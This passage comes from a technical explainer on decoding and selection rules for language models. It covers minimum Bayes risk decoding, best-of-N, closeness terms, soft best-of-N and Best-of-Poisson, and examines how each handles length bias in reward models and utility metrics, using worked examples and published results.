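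MBR selects C because it is typical, and in this example the typical answer happens to be the best. MBR discards rare answers whether they are unusually bad or unusually good. On the second prompt, which asked for complete repair instructions, E had a true quality of 4.0 and C only 1.5, but with the same similarities MBR would still return C.

### Rare outliers and verbose majorities

Müller and Sennrich tested MBR's resistance to outliers by adding untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data of translation systems. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about half of the outputs from beam search were copies too. With MBR, the share was below 10%. Copies appeared among the samples, but they resembled few of the other samples, so their average utilities were low.

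The same should happen to a rare verbose answer. Increasing N makes best-of-N more likely to find such answers, but it mainly gives MBR a better estimate of what is typical.

This protection disappears when most of the candidates are verbose. Suppose the five candidates are A, C and three versions of E with a pairwise similarity of 0.9. Each version of E then has an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for C and 0.33 for A. MBR returns one of the verbose answers, which has a true quality of 1.5, lower than the 1.7 that a random pick would average.

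MBR can amplify the majority's style. In a simple case where the utility is 1 if two answers have the same style and 0 if they don't, MBR becomes a majority vote. If 60% of the reference model's answers are verbose, the verbose style wins 79% of the time with 15 candidates and about 95% of the time with 65. If only 40% are verbose, it wins 21% and 5% of the time. MBR therefore also produces drift, but towards the reference model's usual style rather than the style the reward model prefers. A reference model trained to score well with a length-biased reward model would already write long answers most of the time, and MBR would not shorten them.

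Müller and Sennrich found that MBR translations also overused frequent words and underused rare ones, though less so than beam search. A rare word appears in few of the samples, so a translation that uses it gets little credit for overlap.

### Length bias in the utility

Many utilities count the words or characters that two texts share. They combine precision, the share of the candidate that also appears in the pseudo-reference, with recall, the share of the pseudo-reference that the candidate covers. Translation researchers often use chrF, which applies this formula to short sequences of characters:

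F = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. For example, a 200-word answer might contain all of a 100-word answer plus 100 other words. Measured against the short answer, the long one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Measured against the long answer, the short one has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. With β = 2, the long answer scores 0.83 and the short one 0.56. With β = 0.5, the long answer scores 0.56 and the short one 0.83. So β determines whether MBR favors the long or the short answer, even though it is not explicitly a length setting.

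Müller and Sennrich measured this effect in translation with 100 samples per sentence. The table gives the average length of the outputs in tokens.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| MBR, chrF with β = 0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
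| MBR, BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| MBR, chrF with β = 2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR, chrF with β = 2, symmetrised | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |

For Azerbaijani–English, MBR outputs were 14% shorter than random samples with β = 0.5 and 5% longer with β = 2. Müller and Sennrich concluded that MBR inherits the length bias of its utility function.

They tried to remove the bias by computing each utility in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. This stopped the outputs from being too long but made them shorter than both the human translations and the random samples. One possible reason is that a few very long texts usually pull up the average length, so the most typical text is shorter than average. In the five-answer example, C has 200 tokens and the average is 264.

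*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives a separate adjustable weight to each direction and to how well each candidate and each pseudo-reference scores overall. Sakai and colleagues tested the weights on 12 translation tasks with 256 candidates each. Increasing the weight on the reverse direction steadily worsened results for BLEU and chrF, but improved them for BERTScore, a neural similarity measure, up to moderate weights. They evaluated the translations with the same metrics they used to select them, so these results need some caution.

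### Gains that human raters do not confirm

A metric will rate translations highly if it was used to select them. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call this metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* and measure how misleading it is. For each sentence, they drew 128 translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

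Using the neural metric MetricX as the utility reduced the average MetricX error from 1.58 to 0.66 across 14 language pairs. These translations also scored higher than the greedy ones on XCOMET-XXL, a different neural metric, at 85.5 against 82.3. But scores fell on metrics based on shared words and characters, with chrF dropping from 57.2 to 50.3.

To settle the question, Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. In general, MBR with a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, the MetricX choices were significantly worse. The raters' average error scores for three kinds of Chinese–English text were as follows, with lower scores being better:

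| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | MBR with XCOMET-XXL | MBR with an ensemble of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| User reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.06 |
| Manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 1.58 |

In the user reviews, the score for fluency errors fell from 0.51 with greedy decoding to 0.22 with MetricX, but the score for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller said that an item had not shipped yet but could ship that afternoon. Decoding with either neural metric selected a translation in which the item was out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such errors score well under MetricX because it compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references and never with the source text. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, a candidate with that mistake will match many of the pseudo-references.

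The ensemble ranks the 128 candidates separately by each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. Ranks have no units, so no metric dominates because of its scale. The ensemble in the table combined neural metrics with word-overlap metrics. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and had the best human scores for five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues think it works because different metrics give high scores to different bad translations. If so, an ensemble would help against length bias only if its members differed in how they score length, because the average rank would still favour long answers if every metric did.

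Human raters also did not prefer translations chosen by a single reference-free metric, which is best-of-N, to those from greedy decoding. Metric bias is therefore a problem for both MBR and best-of-N. Earlier studies had found that raters preferred MBR with a single metric, and Kovacs and colleagues suspect that its gains in fluency matter less now that language models have improved. Their own study had only one rater per translation.

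### A language model as the utility

Word overlap is a poor guide to quality in open-ended answers, since two good answers may share few words. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the utility instead. The main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, scores a candidate from 1 to 5 given the prompt and a second candidate presented as the reference answer. The method selects the candidate with the highest average score. The same judge can score answers without a reference, which allows a direct comparison with best-of-N.

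Each of five Llama models generated 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps the candidates fairly similar. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Selection rule | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Average change from greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | – |
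| Longest candidate | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.5 |
| Best-of-30 with the judge | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | +1.7 |
| MBR with the judge | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.6 |
| MBR with BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.5 |
| MBR with SFR-Embedder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.4 |

MBR gained about twice as much as best-of-N with the same judge. It also beat best-of-N with each of five other judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10. Compared with greedy decoding, MBR raised the score by 0.22 to 0.41 points, while best-of-N changed the score by −0.01 to 0.24.

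But a dedicated reward model is a stronger baseline than a judge without a reference. Best-of-30 with the reward model Starling-RM-7B gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues point out that Starling's continuous scores can separate answers that would tie on a five-point scale. Their largest judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gained more than both, at 0.41. MT-Bench doesn't control for length, and the comparison doesn't include the lengths of the answers Starling chose, so verbosity may account for some of Starling's gain.

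Human evaluators preferred MBR's answer to the greedy one in 30% of 60 comparisons, preferred the greedy answer in 17%, and called the rest draws. Leaving out the draws, MBR won 18 to 10, but chance alone would produce a margin that large nearly one time in five. Evaluators preferred best-of-N's answer to the greedy one in 22% of comparisons and the greedy answer in 18%.

MBR with Prometheus chose longer answers, on average, than either greedy decoding or best-of-N with the same judge, though Wu and colleagues report the lengths only as a chart. For the two Llama-3 models, 72% of the MBR answers contained at least one bulleted or numbered list, compared with 69% for best-of-N and 70% for greedy decoding. Replacing best-of-N with MBR therefore increased the drift in length here, although the win rates improved even after length control.

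Averaging over 30 pseudo-references reduces the judge's random errors, which may explain part of MBR's advantage, but it can't remove a consistent bias. Suppose the judge's score for candidate yᵢ against pseudo-reference yⱼ is

u(yᵢ, yⱼ) = q(yᵢ) + b(yᵢ) + eᵢⱼ,

where q is the quality the judge perceives, b is its bonus for length and e is an error that varies from one comparison to the next. The average of the errors shrinks as N grows, but b(yᵢ) is the same in every comparison and stays at full size. The scoring instructions may have contributed to such a bonus, because they told Prometheus to consider depth and level of detail.

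The problem is worse with SFR-Embedder, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The utility is the similarity between two such lists. MBR with this utility chose much longer answers than MBR with the judge, and its length-controlled win rate fell below that of greedy decoding. A long answer that touches on many points may resemble most of the other candidates, even if none of them needed all those points. The result depends on the embedding model, since another one, Nomic, improved the win rates of the two Llama-2 models tested with it by 1.6 points on average.

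MBR with Prometheus helped most with writing tasks and less with mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because fewer candidates are correct on reasoning tasks, and the judge may struggle to evaluate them. If only 3 of 30 solutions are right and the wrong ones resemble each other, the consensus is wrong.

### Candidates in several formats

When a prompt allows several good formats, such as a short paragraph, a list or a table, the most central candidate can be a mixture that no one would choose. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service prompt that asked for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Two candidates were lists of steps, three were emails and one combined the two. Standard MBR chose the combination, even though the prompt had asked for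 only one.

The same can happen with length. If half the answers have about 100 tokens and half about 500, a utility that subtracts the squared difference in length would favour an answer of 300 tokens, a length that neither group has.

To see how often this matters, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidates with known variation in format, emotion or conversational purpose. They checked whether MBR would still pick the same candidate if it chose only among candidates of that type. When the candidates varied in format, it did in 39% of cases with BERTScore and 53% with BLEURT, another neural similarity measure.

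They then changed the utility so that a candidate's score depends mainly on answers with a similar structure, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench by up to 13.7 percentage points. In the customer-service example, the modified rule chose an email, the more common format. The rule avoids a muddled answer but doesn't test whether the more common format is better. If most candidates use lists, it may return a list even more reliably than standard MBR does.

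### Reducing the number of comparisons

The quadratic growth in comparisons matters most when each one needs a call to a language model. With 30 candidates, Wu and colleagues' method takes about 900 judge calls for a single prompt. For Llama-2-70B, the gains levelled off at around 20 candidates, which would take about 400 calls. Speculative decoding, which uses a small model to draft tokens for a larger one to check, cut the average time per answer from 59.3 to 52.9 seconds in one test. Wu and colleagues also trained language models on the MBR choices, which avoids the comparisons at selection time, but the trained models' answers grew longer with every round of training.

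A cheap utility can be much faster. If the utility is the cosine similarity between embeddings, scaled to length one, the average similarity of a candidate to all N answers equals its similarity to the average embedding:

(1/N) Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ = eᵢ · ē, where ē = (1/N) Σⱼ eⱼ.

This gives exactly the same choice with N comparisons instead of N². The shortcut doesn't work for a language-model judge, which has to read each pair. A simple way to approximate the result with a judge is to compare each candidate with only a few randomly chosen others. With 64 candidates and 8 comparisons for each, that takes 512 calls instead of 4,096, but the averages are noisier. The software library *mbrs* (2024) cites two more refined methods from machine translation. Confidence-based pruning drops candidates that are unlikely to win before comparing them further. Centroid-based MBR compares candidates with the centres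 of groups of similar answers.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when answers have a simple structure, the best one can often be calculated directly from the samples instead of chosen from among them, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of samples. For example, if the answers are numerical estimates and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is their mean, even if no candidate gave that number. There is no comparable way to average whole essays.

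A two-step method first discards most candidates using a score that takes less compute than MBR. Kovacs and colleagues cut the 128 translations to 32 with metrics that need no reference, then applied MBR to the rest. This takes 128 scores and 1,024 comparisons instead of 16,384. Human raters gave one such combination lower error scores than greedy decoding on English–German news, reviews and speech, but higher ones on Chinese–English news and manuals.

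Filtering with a length-biased reward model would bring back the bias that MBR was meant to avoid. Of the five hypothetical answers, the three with the highest rewards are C, D and E. Among these three, the average similarity is 0.75 for D, 0.73 for C and 0.53 for E. MBR returns D instead of C, because the filter removed the short answers that had made C typical.

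## Adding a closeness term to the reward

Minimum Bayes risk decoding ignores the reward model, and best-of-N ignores how typical an answer is. A closeness term combines the two kinds of information by adding a bonus for candidates that are typical of the reference model:

score(y) = r(x, y) + β · closeness(y).

The constant β sets how many reward points one unit of closeness is worth. The usual reason for staying close to the reference model, given in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), is that answers that are improbable under that model are more likely to exploit errors in the reward model. This reason applies only partly to length bias, because a padded answer is not unusual for a model that normally writes long answers.

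Researchers have measured closeness either by an answer's probability under the reference model or by its average similarity to the other candidates. The choice of measure affects length bias because an answer's probability falls steeply as the answer gets longer.

### The probability of the answer

Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short replies to emails, is an early example. It used a neural network to score a fixed set of possible replies. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), the network's training used common replies as wrong answers more often than rare ones, so the network learned to favour long and specific replies. The developers therefore added α·log P(y) to the score, where P(y) is the reply's probability under a language model, and tuned α in live experiments. For the message "Did you manage to print the document?", the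 first suggestion was "It's printed." without the term and "Yes, I did." with it.

The version for best-of-N comes from reinforcement learning, where training often subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the reference model. Jinnai and colleagues apply the same penalty to a single answer. A rule that returns y gives it a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0, so the divergence has only one term:

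KL = 1 · log(1 / π(y | x)) = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of y under the reference model. Subtracting β times this divergence from the reward gives

score(y) = r(x, y) + β log π(y | x).

With β = 0 this is best-of-N. With a very large β, the rule returns the most probable candidate, whatever its reward.

### The hidden length penalty

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, like the translation scores described earlier. If each token costs c nats on average, an answer of L tokens has a log-probability of about −c·L. *REFA* (2024) uses the same approximation in an argument about training. The selection rule then becomes

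score(y) ≈ r(x, y) − β · c · L,

which is a linear length penalty of β·c points per token.

Suppose the reference model averages one nat per token, or a typical token probability of about 37%. With β = 0.005, the five hypothetical answers get the same scores as under an explicit penalty of 0.005 points per token, and the rule picks C. With β = 0.02, the rule picks A, as the explicit penalty of 0.02 did.

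This comparison comes from the formula and an assumed penalty per token, not from an experiment. Measurements by Ichihara and colleagues support the assumption. For answers from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the correlation between length and probability ranged from −0.85 to −0.92 across three sets of prompts. They also note that selection with the KL term tends to favour shorter outputs.

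Replacing the reference model changes the hidden length penalty, even if β stays the same. For example, if a more confident model averages only 0.3 nats per token, a β of 0.005 gives a penalty of 0.0015 per token, and the rule returns D instead of C.

Unlike an explicit penalty, the hidden one is also smaller for predictable tokens. Suppose answer E consists largely of stock phrases that add 0.4 nats per token, while the other answers still add one nat per token. E then loses 0.005 × 0.4 × 600 = 1.2 points instead of 3.0. Its score is 3.3, and it beats C. The term therefore penalizes formulaic padding least and names, figures and unusual words most, although such words are often the useful content of an answer.

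### Dividing the log-probability by length

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct length penalty:

score(y) = r(x, y) + (β / L) · log π(y | x).

If every answer has an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, the closeness term adds −β to every score, and E still wins as it does under plain best-of-N. If E is predictable padding that averages −0.4 nats per token while the others average −1, the term adds 0.6β to E's lead. Dividing by length therefore removes the accidental correction for length and can reward padding.

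An average over tokens can have its own length bias. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and selected five per problem by average log-probability and similar measures. The selected solutions had longer reasoning steps than the rest. The first token of a step tends to have a low log-probability because the reasoning can branch there, and a longer step averages it with more tokens that are easier to predict. In one of their examples, an 8-token step began with a log-probability of −6.69 and averaged −2.15, while a 67-token step began at −5.48 and averaged −0.41.

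Total length had a much weaker effect than step length. Wang and colleagues reduce the bias by leaving out the first token of every step, or by using a regression to subtract the effect of the share of tokens that come first in a step. They were selecting training data, so best-of-N results could differ, but the same dilution would favour an answer with long paragraphs over one with short ones.

Results from training also need care because omitting the division by length can have the opposite effect there. *SimPO* (2024) trains language models with the average log-probability as the reward and reports that using the sum instead led to longer, worse answers. In best-of-N, using the sum favours shorter answers. The effects differ because training can change the probabilities. When the preferred answer is the longer one, its summed log-probability usually starts lower, so training has to inflate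 the probability of long text to put that answer ahead.

### Average similarity to the other candidates

Jinnai and colleagues proposed MBR-BoN, which uses the average similarity from MBR as the closeness term:

score(y) = r(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ).

Setting β = 0 gives best-of-N, and letting β grow without limit gives MBR. The table shows the rule applied to the five answers, using the similarities assumed earlier. The averages again leave out each answer's similarity to itself, which only rescales β.

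| Answer | Reward | Average similarity | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| B | 2.60 | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.85 |
| C | 4.00 | 0.80 | 4.80 | **6.40** |
| D | 4.25 | 0.70 | **4.95** | 6.35 |
| E | 4.50 | 0.40 | 4.90 | 5.70 |

E wins for any β below about 0.83, D wins between that and 2.5, and C wins above 2.5.

The combined score still includes the reward, which is an advantage over MBR alone when a prompt needs a long answer. On the second hypothetical prompt, which asked for complete repair instructions, E has a reward of 7.0 and D has 4.25. E is still selected for any β up to about 9, whereas MBR alone would select C.

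The term shortens the selected answers only if average similarity falls as length rises. In the five-answer example, the correlation between the two is −0.67. A developer can compute this correlation within each prompt from the candidates, without human labels. If most candidates are verbose, the correlation turns positive and the term adds to the drift toward longer answers. In the earlier pool of A, C and three versions of E, the long answers have both the highest reward and the highest average similarity, so one of them is selected for every β.

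The similarity measure can also introduce a length bias. A measure that favours long answers, as SFR-Embedder did in MBR, would add to the reward model's own bias towards them.

The term also can't grow with the length of an answer. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, a β of 3 can shift the gap between two candidates by at most 3 points. The reward model in the example would give an irrelevant 2,000-token answer a length bonus of 10 points, more than the term could offset.

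### Why average similarity measures distance

Jinnai and colleagues prove that the MBR choice is the candidate with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the sample. One probability distribution can be turned into another by moving probability between answers. Each move counts as the amount moved times the dissimilarity of the two answers, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total.

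The proof is short because one of the distributions is so simple:

1. A rule that returns y puts all the probability on y.
2. The sample gives each of the N candidates a probability of 1/N.
3. All the probability starts at y, so there is only one way to turn the first distribution into the second, which is to move 1/N to each candidate.
4. The total cost is therefore (1/N) Σⱼ C(y, yⱼ), where C is the dissimilarity.
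5. If C is 1 minus the similarity, or simply its negative, the candidate with the lowest cost is the one with the highest average similarity.

For C in the five-answer example, the distance is one fifth of the sum of 0.15, 0.10, 0, 0.05 and 0.50, or 0.16. For E it is 0.48. MBR-BoN subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward, just as the KL version subtracts a multiple of the divergence.

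The two distances treat small changes in wording differently. The paper's example sentences, "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it.", are entirely different outcomes under the KL divergence but close under a Wasserstein distance based on meaning. Jinnai and colleagues also point out that the number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound on the KL divergence grows exponentially with the divergence, which makes such a bound impractical with 128 candidates.

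To compare the measures, they embedded 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and computed how far each answer lay from the centre of its group along the main directions of variation among the embeddings. The correlation between this distance and average similarity was −0.57 with 2 dimensions and −0.85 with 10, while the correlation with log-probability was only about 0.08 in both cases. The correlation with similarity is partly built in, since the similarities and distances came from the same embeddings. The weak correlation with log-probability is more informative, because it shows that a probable answer is not necessarily typical in meaning.

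### Tests of MBR-BoN

Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's preference dataset. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 3-billion-parameter Dolly model each generated up to 128 answers per prompt, of at most 256 tokens each. Three reward models from 2022 and 2023 served as proxies, and Eurus-RM-7B was the gold reward model. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' scores had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold scores, so the test covers proxies that are weak by current standards.

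MBR-BoN achieved higher gold scores than both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. The KL version mostly did not improve on best-of-N, and where it did, the gains were marginal.

The researchers chose β by comparing gold scores on 1,000 development prompts. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 2 for two of the proxies. For the third, OASST, it was 20 on all three datasets, the largest value they tried, so a stronger term might have worked better. In a later check, ten development prompts were enough to find a β that beat best-of-N. A developer would still need independent judgements of quality for those ten prompts, either from people or from a better evaluator.

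The benefit of MBR-BoN depended on how poorly the proxy matched the gold standard. When the gold standard was a closely related reward model, with a correlation of 0.66, the best β was near zero and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. When the same proxy had a correlation of 0.20 or 0.29 with the gold standard, the best β was between 0.1 and 1.0.

Computing the similarities added little computation because they came from embeddings. Generating 128 answers took 134 seconds on one older graphics processor, and computing the similarities took 2 seconds.

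All these comparisons relied on reward models. The paper's only other evaluator was GPT-4o, which rated language models trained on the selected answers. It scored models trained on MBR-BoN's choices higher than those trained on best-of-N's. But GPT-4o was instructed to consider depth and level of detail, so it may also have favoured length.

### Random selection and worst-case rewards

Ichihara and colleagues explain why a closeness term should protect against errors in the reward. Their proofs cover stochastic versions of the two rules, which draw the answer at random from a distribution q over the candidates. The rule chooses q to maximise

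(average reward under q) − β · D(q, π),

where D is either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance from the reference model. Soft best-of-N, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses, is a related method that sets its selection probabilities from the proxy rewards.

For the KL version, they apply a theorem that Brekelmans and colleagues proved in 2022. The best q is the same as the one that maximises average reward in the worst case, when an imagined opponent may lower the reward of each answer by an amount Δ(y), subject to

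Σ π(y | x) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

No term of this sum can exceed 1, so the opponent can take at most −β·log π(y | x) from any answer's score, which is the amount the deterministic KL rule subtracts. For an answer that averages one nat per token, this is β points per token. At that rate, the rule guards against a reward model that overrates each answer by up to β points per token, the kind of length bias in the five-answer example. Ichihara and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about length, but it follows from their constraint.

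In the Wasserstein version, the opponent lowers each reward by β·Δ(y), and Δ can differ between two answers by at most their dissimilarity. A further term cancels any reduction that applies equally to all answers. C and E have a similarity of 0.50, so with β = 1 the opponent can lower E's reward relative to C's by at most 0.5 points, which equals E's lead. With β = 3, the limit is 1.5 points. This limit does not depend on length or probability, so the rule protects against errors of any kind as long as similar answers have similar errors.

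The theorems don't strictly apply to the deterministic rules, and the researchers did not check whether the errors of real reward models stay within the assumed limits.

### Deterministic rules did better

Ichihara and colleagues then compared the rules on the same three datasets, using five proxies and 128 answers per prompt from the Mistral model. The table gives win rates against best-of-N, averaged over the proxies. Eurus-RM-7B was the judge, and ties counted as half a win.

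| Rule | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR-BoN | 50.1% | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| Stochastic Wasserstein version | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| KL rule | 39.8% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Stochastic KL version | 17.0% | 27.2% | 13.9% |
| MBR alone | 34.3% | 41.3% | 32.0% |
| Random candidate | 22.1% | 32.2% | 17.3% |

MBR-BoN's lead on harmlessness comes almost entirely from two proxies, SHP-Large and SHP-XL, where it won 62.2% and 57.1% of the time. SHP-Large is the small proxy from the first section that did slightly worse than random selection on these prompts, and SHP-XL correlated at only 0.14 with the gold scores. With SHP-Large, MBR alone also beat best-of-N, at 57.4%, which means much of the gain came from giving less weight to a nearly useless reward. In the other 13 combinations of proxy and dataset, MBR-BoN won between 49.0% and 52.5%. With the strongest proxy, RM-Mistral-7B,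 it won 49.9% on all three datasets.

The stochastic Wasserstein version performed almost the same as best-of-N, with win rates between 49.5% and 51.2%. Despite its theoretical guarantee, it did not measurably outperform the deterministic rule.

The KL rule did badly even though the researchers had tuned β for it. In all 15 combinations, the best value was 0.0001, the smallest they tried, which suggests that leaving the term out would have been best. On AlpacaFarm with SHP-Large, the rule's win rate was only 26.4%, below the 30.3% for a random candidate. Differences in reward scale may explain this. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of 128 answers had a standard deviation of 1,039 nats, so even a β of 0.0001 would shift scores by about 0.1 points. That could outweigh the reward if a proxy's scores lie close together. However, the 1,039 figure is suspiciously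 high. The mean negative log-probability was 1,854 nats, which would be more than 7 nats per token even for answers at the 256-token limit.

Ichihara and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the weak relation between an answer's probability and its quality. The correlation between probability and gold score was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness, so favouring probable answers helped little or not at all.

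The stochastic KL version did worse than a random candidate in 10 of the 15 combinations. It selects answers with probability proportional to π(y | x)·exp(r/β). With β = 20, the value chosen most often, the reward hardly affects the result. In the five-answer example, if each token lowers the log-probability by one nat, A would be e⁷⁰ times as probable as B, so the rule would almost always return A, the shortest and worst answer.

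It is harder to explain why tuning did not find a better β. The formula turns into best-of-N as β approaches zero, so a small enough β should give a win rate close to 50%. The researchers suggest that the real reward errors exceeded the limits in their theorem, but that wouldn't prevent a tiny β from reproducing best-of-N. The cause may also be numerical, since ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a probability of e⁻¹⁸⁵⁴ to zero. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the rule itself.

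### Length in these experiments

Neither paper reports the length of the answers that its closeness terms select, so their effect on length bias must be inferred. This inference is well supported for the KL rule, because length and probability are strongly linked, but much less certain for MBR-BoN.

Ichihara and colleagues do give an indirect measure of length for best-of-N and for a simple rule that they designed to offset the preference for short answers:

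score(y) = r(x, y) − β/L.

This rule favours longer answers. With β = 20, it subtracts 0.4 points from a 50-token answer and 0.08 from a 250-token one. It selected longer answers than best-of-N and had a win rate of at least 50% against it in 14 of the 15 combinations. Its win rate averaged 50.7% on AlpacaFarm, 52.6% on harmlessness and 50.7% on helpfulness.

A rule that increases length bias therefore matched MBR-BoN on gold score. Longer answers may really have been better, since few answers under 256 tokens contain much padding. Among the five candidates that OASST scored highest for each prompt, the correlation between length and gold score was 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 among all candidates.

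The gold model's own bias is an equally plausible explanation. The model, Eurus-RM-7b, was one of the eight length-biased reward models in Huang and colleagues' tests, and such a bias makes a rule that shortens answers look worse than it is. This may partly explain the KL rule's poor results and, if MBR-BoN also selected shorter answers, its small gains. The token limit also excluded the most serious cases, because answers D and E, at 350 and 600 tokens, were too long to be candidates.

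## Softer selection and limits on the number of candidates

Length penalties, fitted corrections and closeness terms all change the candidates' scores. Other rules keep the scores unchanged but rely on them less when choosing an answer, so an inflated score does less damage. These rules need no estimate of the length bias.

### Fewer candidates

The simplest way to weaken selection is to draw fewer candidates. In the first section's table of extra lengths, cutting N from 64 to 4 reduces the excess from 70 to 31 tokens and saves 94% of the computation used to generate answers. In the five-answer example, choosing between two random candidates gave an average true quality of 2.15, compared with 1.5 for choosing among all five.

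The number of candidates, N, gives only coarse control over the strength of selection when it is small. On average, a single candidate outranks half of the reference model's answers and the better of two outranks two thirds, and no N gives a value in between.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N scores N candidates as usual, then draws one at random with a probability that rises with its reward:

P(return yᵢ) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/T).

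The temperature T sets how strictly the rule follows the rewards. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-N, and as T grows without limit, it becomes a random pick. In the five-answer example with T = 1, the rule returns E 39% of the time, D 30% and C 24%.

| Rule | Expected length (tokens) | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 264 | 2.00 |
| Soft, T = 4 | 309 | 2.11 |
| Soft, T = 2 | 345 | 2.16 |
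| Soft, T = 1 | 394 | **2.18** |
| Soft, T = 0.5 | 445 | 2.08 |
| Soft, T = 0.25 | 503 | 1.88 |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 1.50 |

The best temperature is about 1.2, but the expected quality there is only 2.18, compared with 3.0 for answer C. Softer selection can't reach 3.0 because it always gives E and D a higher probability than C. Any rule that never favours a lower-scoring answer over a higher-scoring one has the same problem. In this example, the best such rule picks at random from C, D and E, for an expected quality of 2.33.

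Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect soft best-of-N, but multiplying the rewards does. If a second reward model gave the same answers rewards ten times as large, T = 1 would act like T = 0.1 and return E 92% of the time. So T needs tuning for each reward model, as a length penalty does.

With many candidates, soft best-of-N approximates a distribution proportional to π(y | x)·exp(r/T), where π is the reference model. This distribution has the highest average reward for its KL divergence from π. The stochastic KL rule that Ichihara and colleagues tested uses the same formula to weight candidates already drawn from π, so the reference model's probability counts twice, which creates a hidden penalty on long answers. Soft best-of-N avoids this penalty because it weights the drawn candidates only by exp(r/T).

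The extra candidates raise the average reward only a little if T is high. For normally distributed rewards and a very large pool, soft best-of-N raises the average by σ_r/T standard deviations, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards. With T = σ_r, the increase is one standard deviation, about the same as the 1.03 from ordinary best-of-4.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and T. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each prompt, it draws a whole number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 candidates and returns the one with the highest reward. Since μ can be any positive number, the average number of candidates, μ + 1, can be fractional, such as 1.5.

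Let u be an answer's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest of all possible answers to 1 for the highest. The selected answer ranks below u only if all n′ + 1 candidates do. Averaging over the possible values of n′ gives

P(rank ≤ u) = u · exp(−μ(1 − u)),

and differentiating gives the density (1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u)).

The paper compares the Best-of-Poisson distribution with the theoretically optimal one, assuming the rewards are uniformly distributed. When both have the same average reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. However, the number of candidates varies randomly between prompts. With μ = 3, the average is four, but 5% of prompts get only one.

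Best-of-Poisson gives fine control over the strength of selection, but it still chooses among candidates the same way as best-of-n. If the reference model wrote each of the five example answers equally often, expected quality would peak at about 2.05 when μ is near 1.

### The hacking threshold

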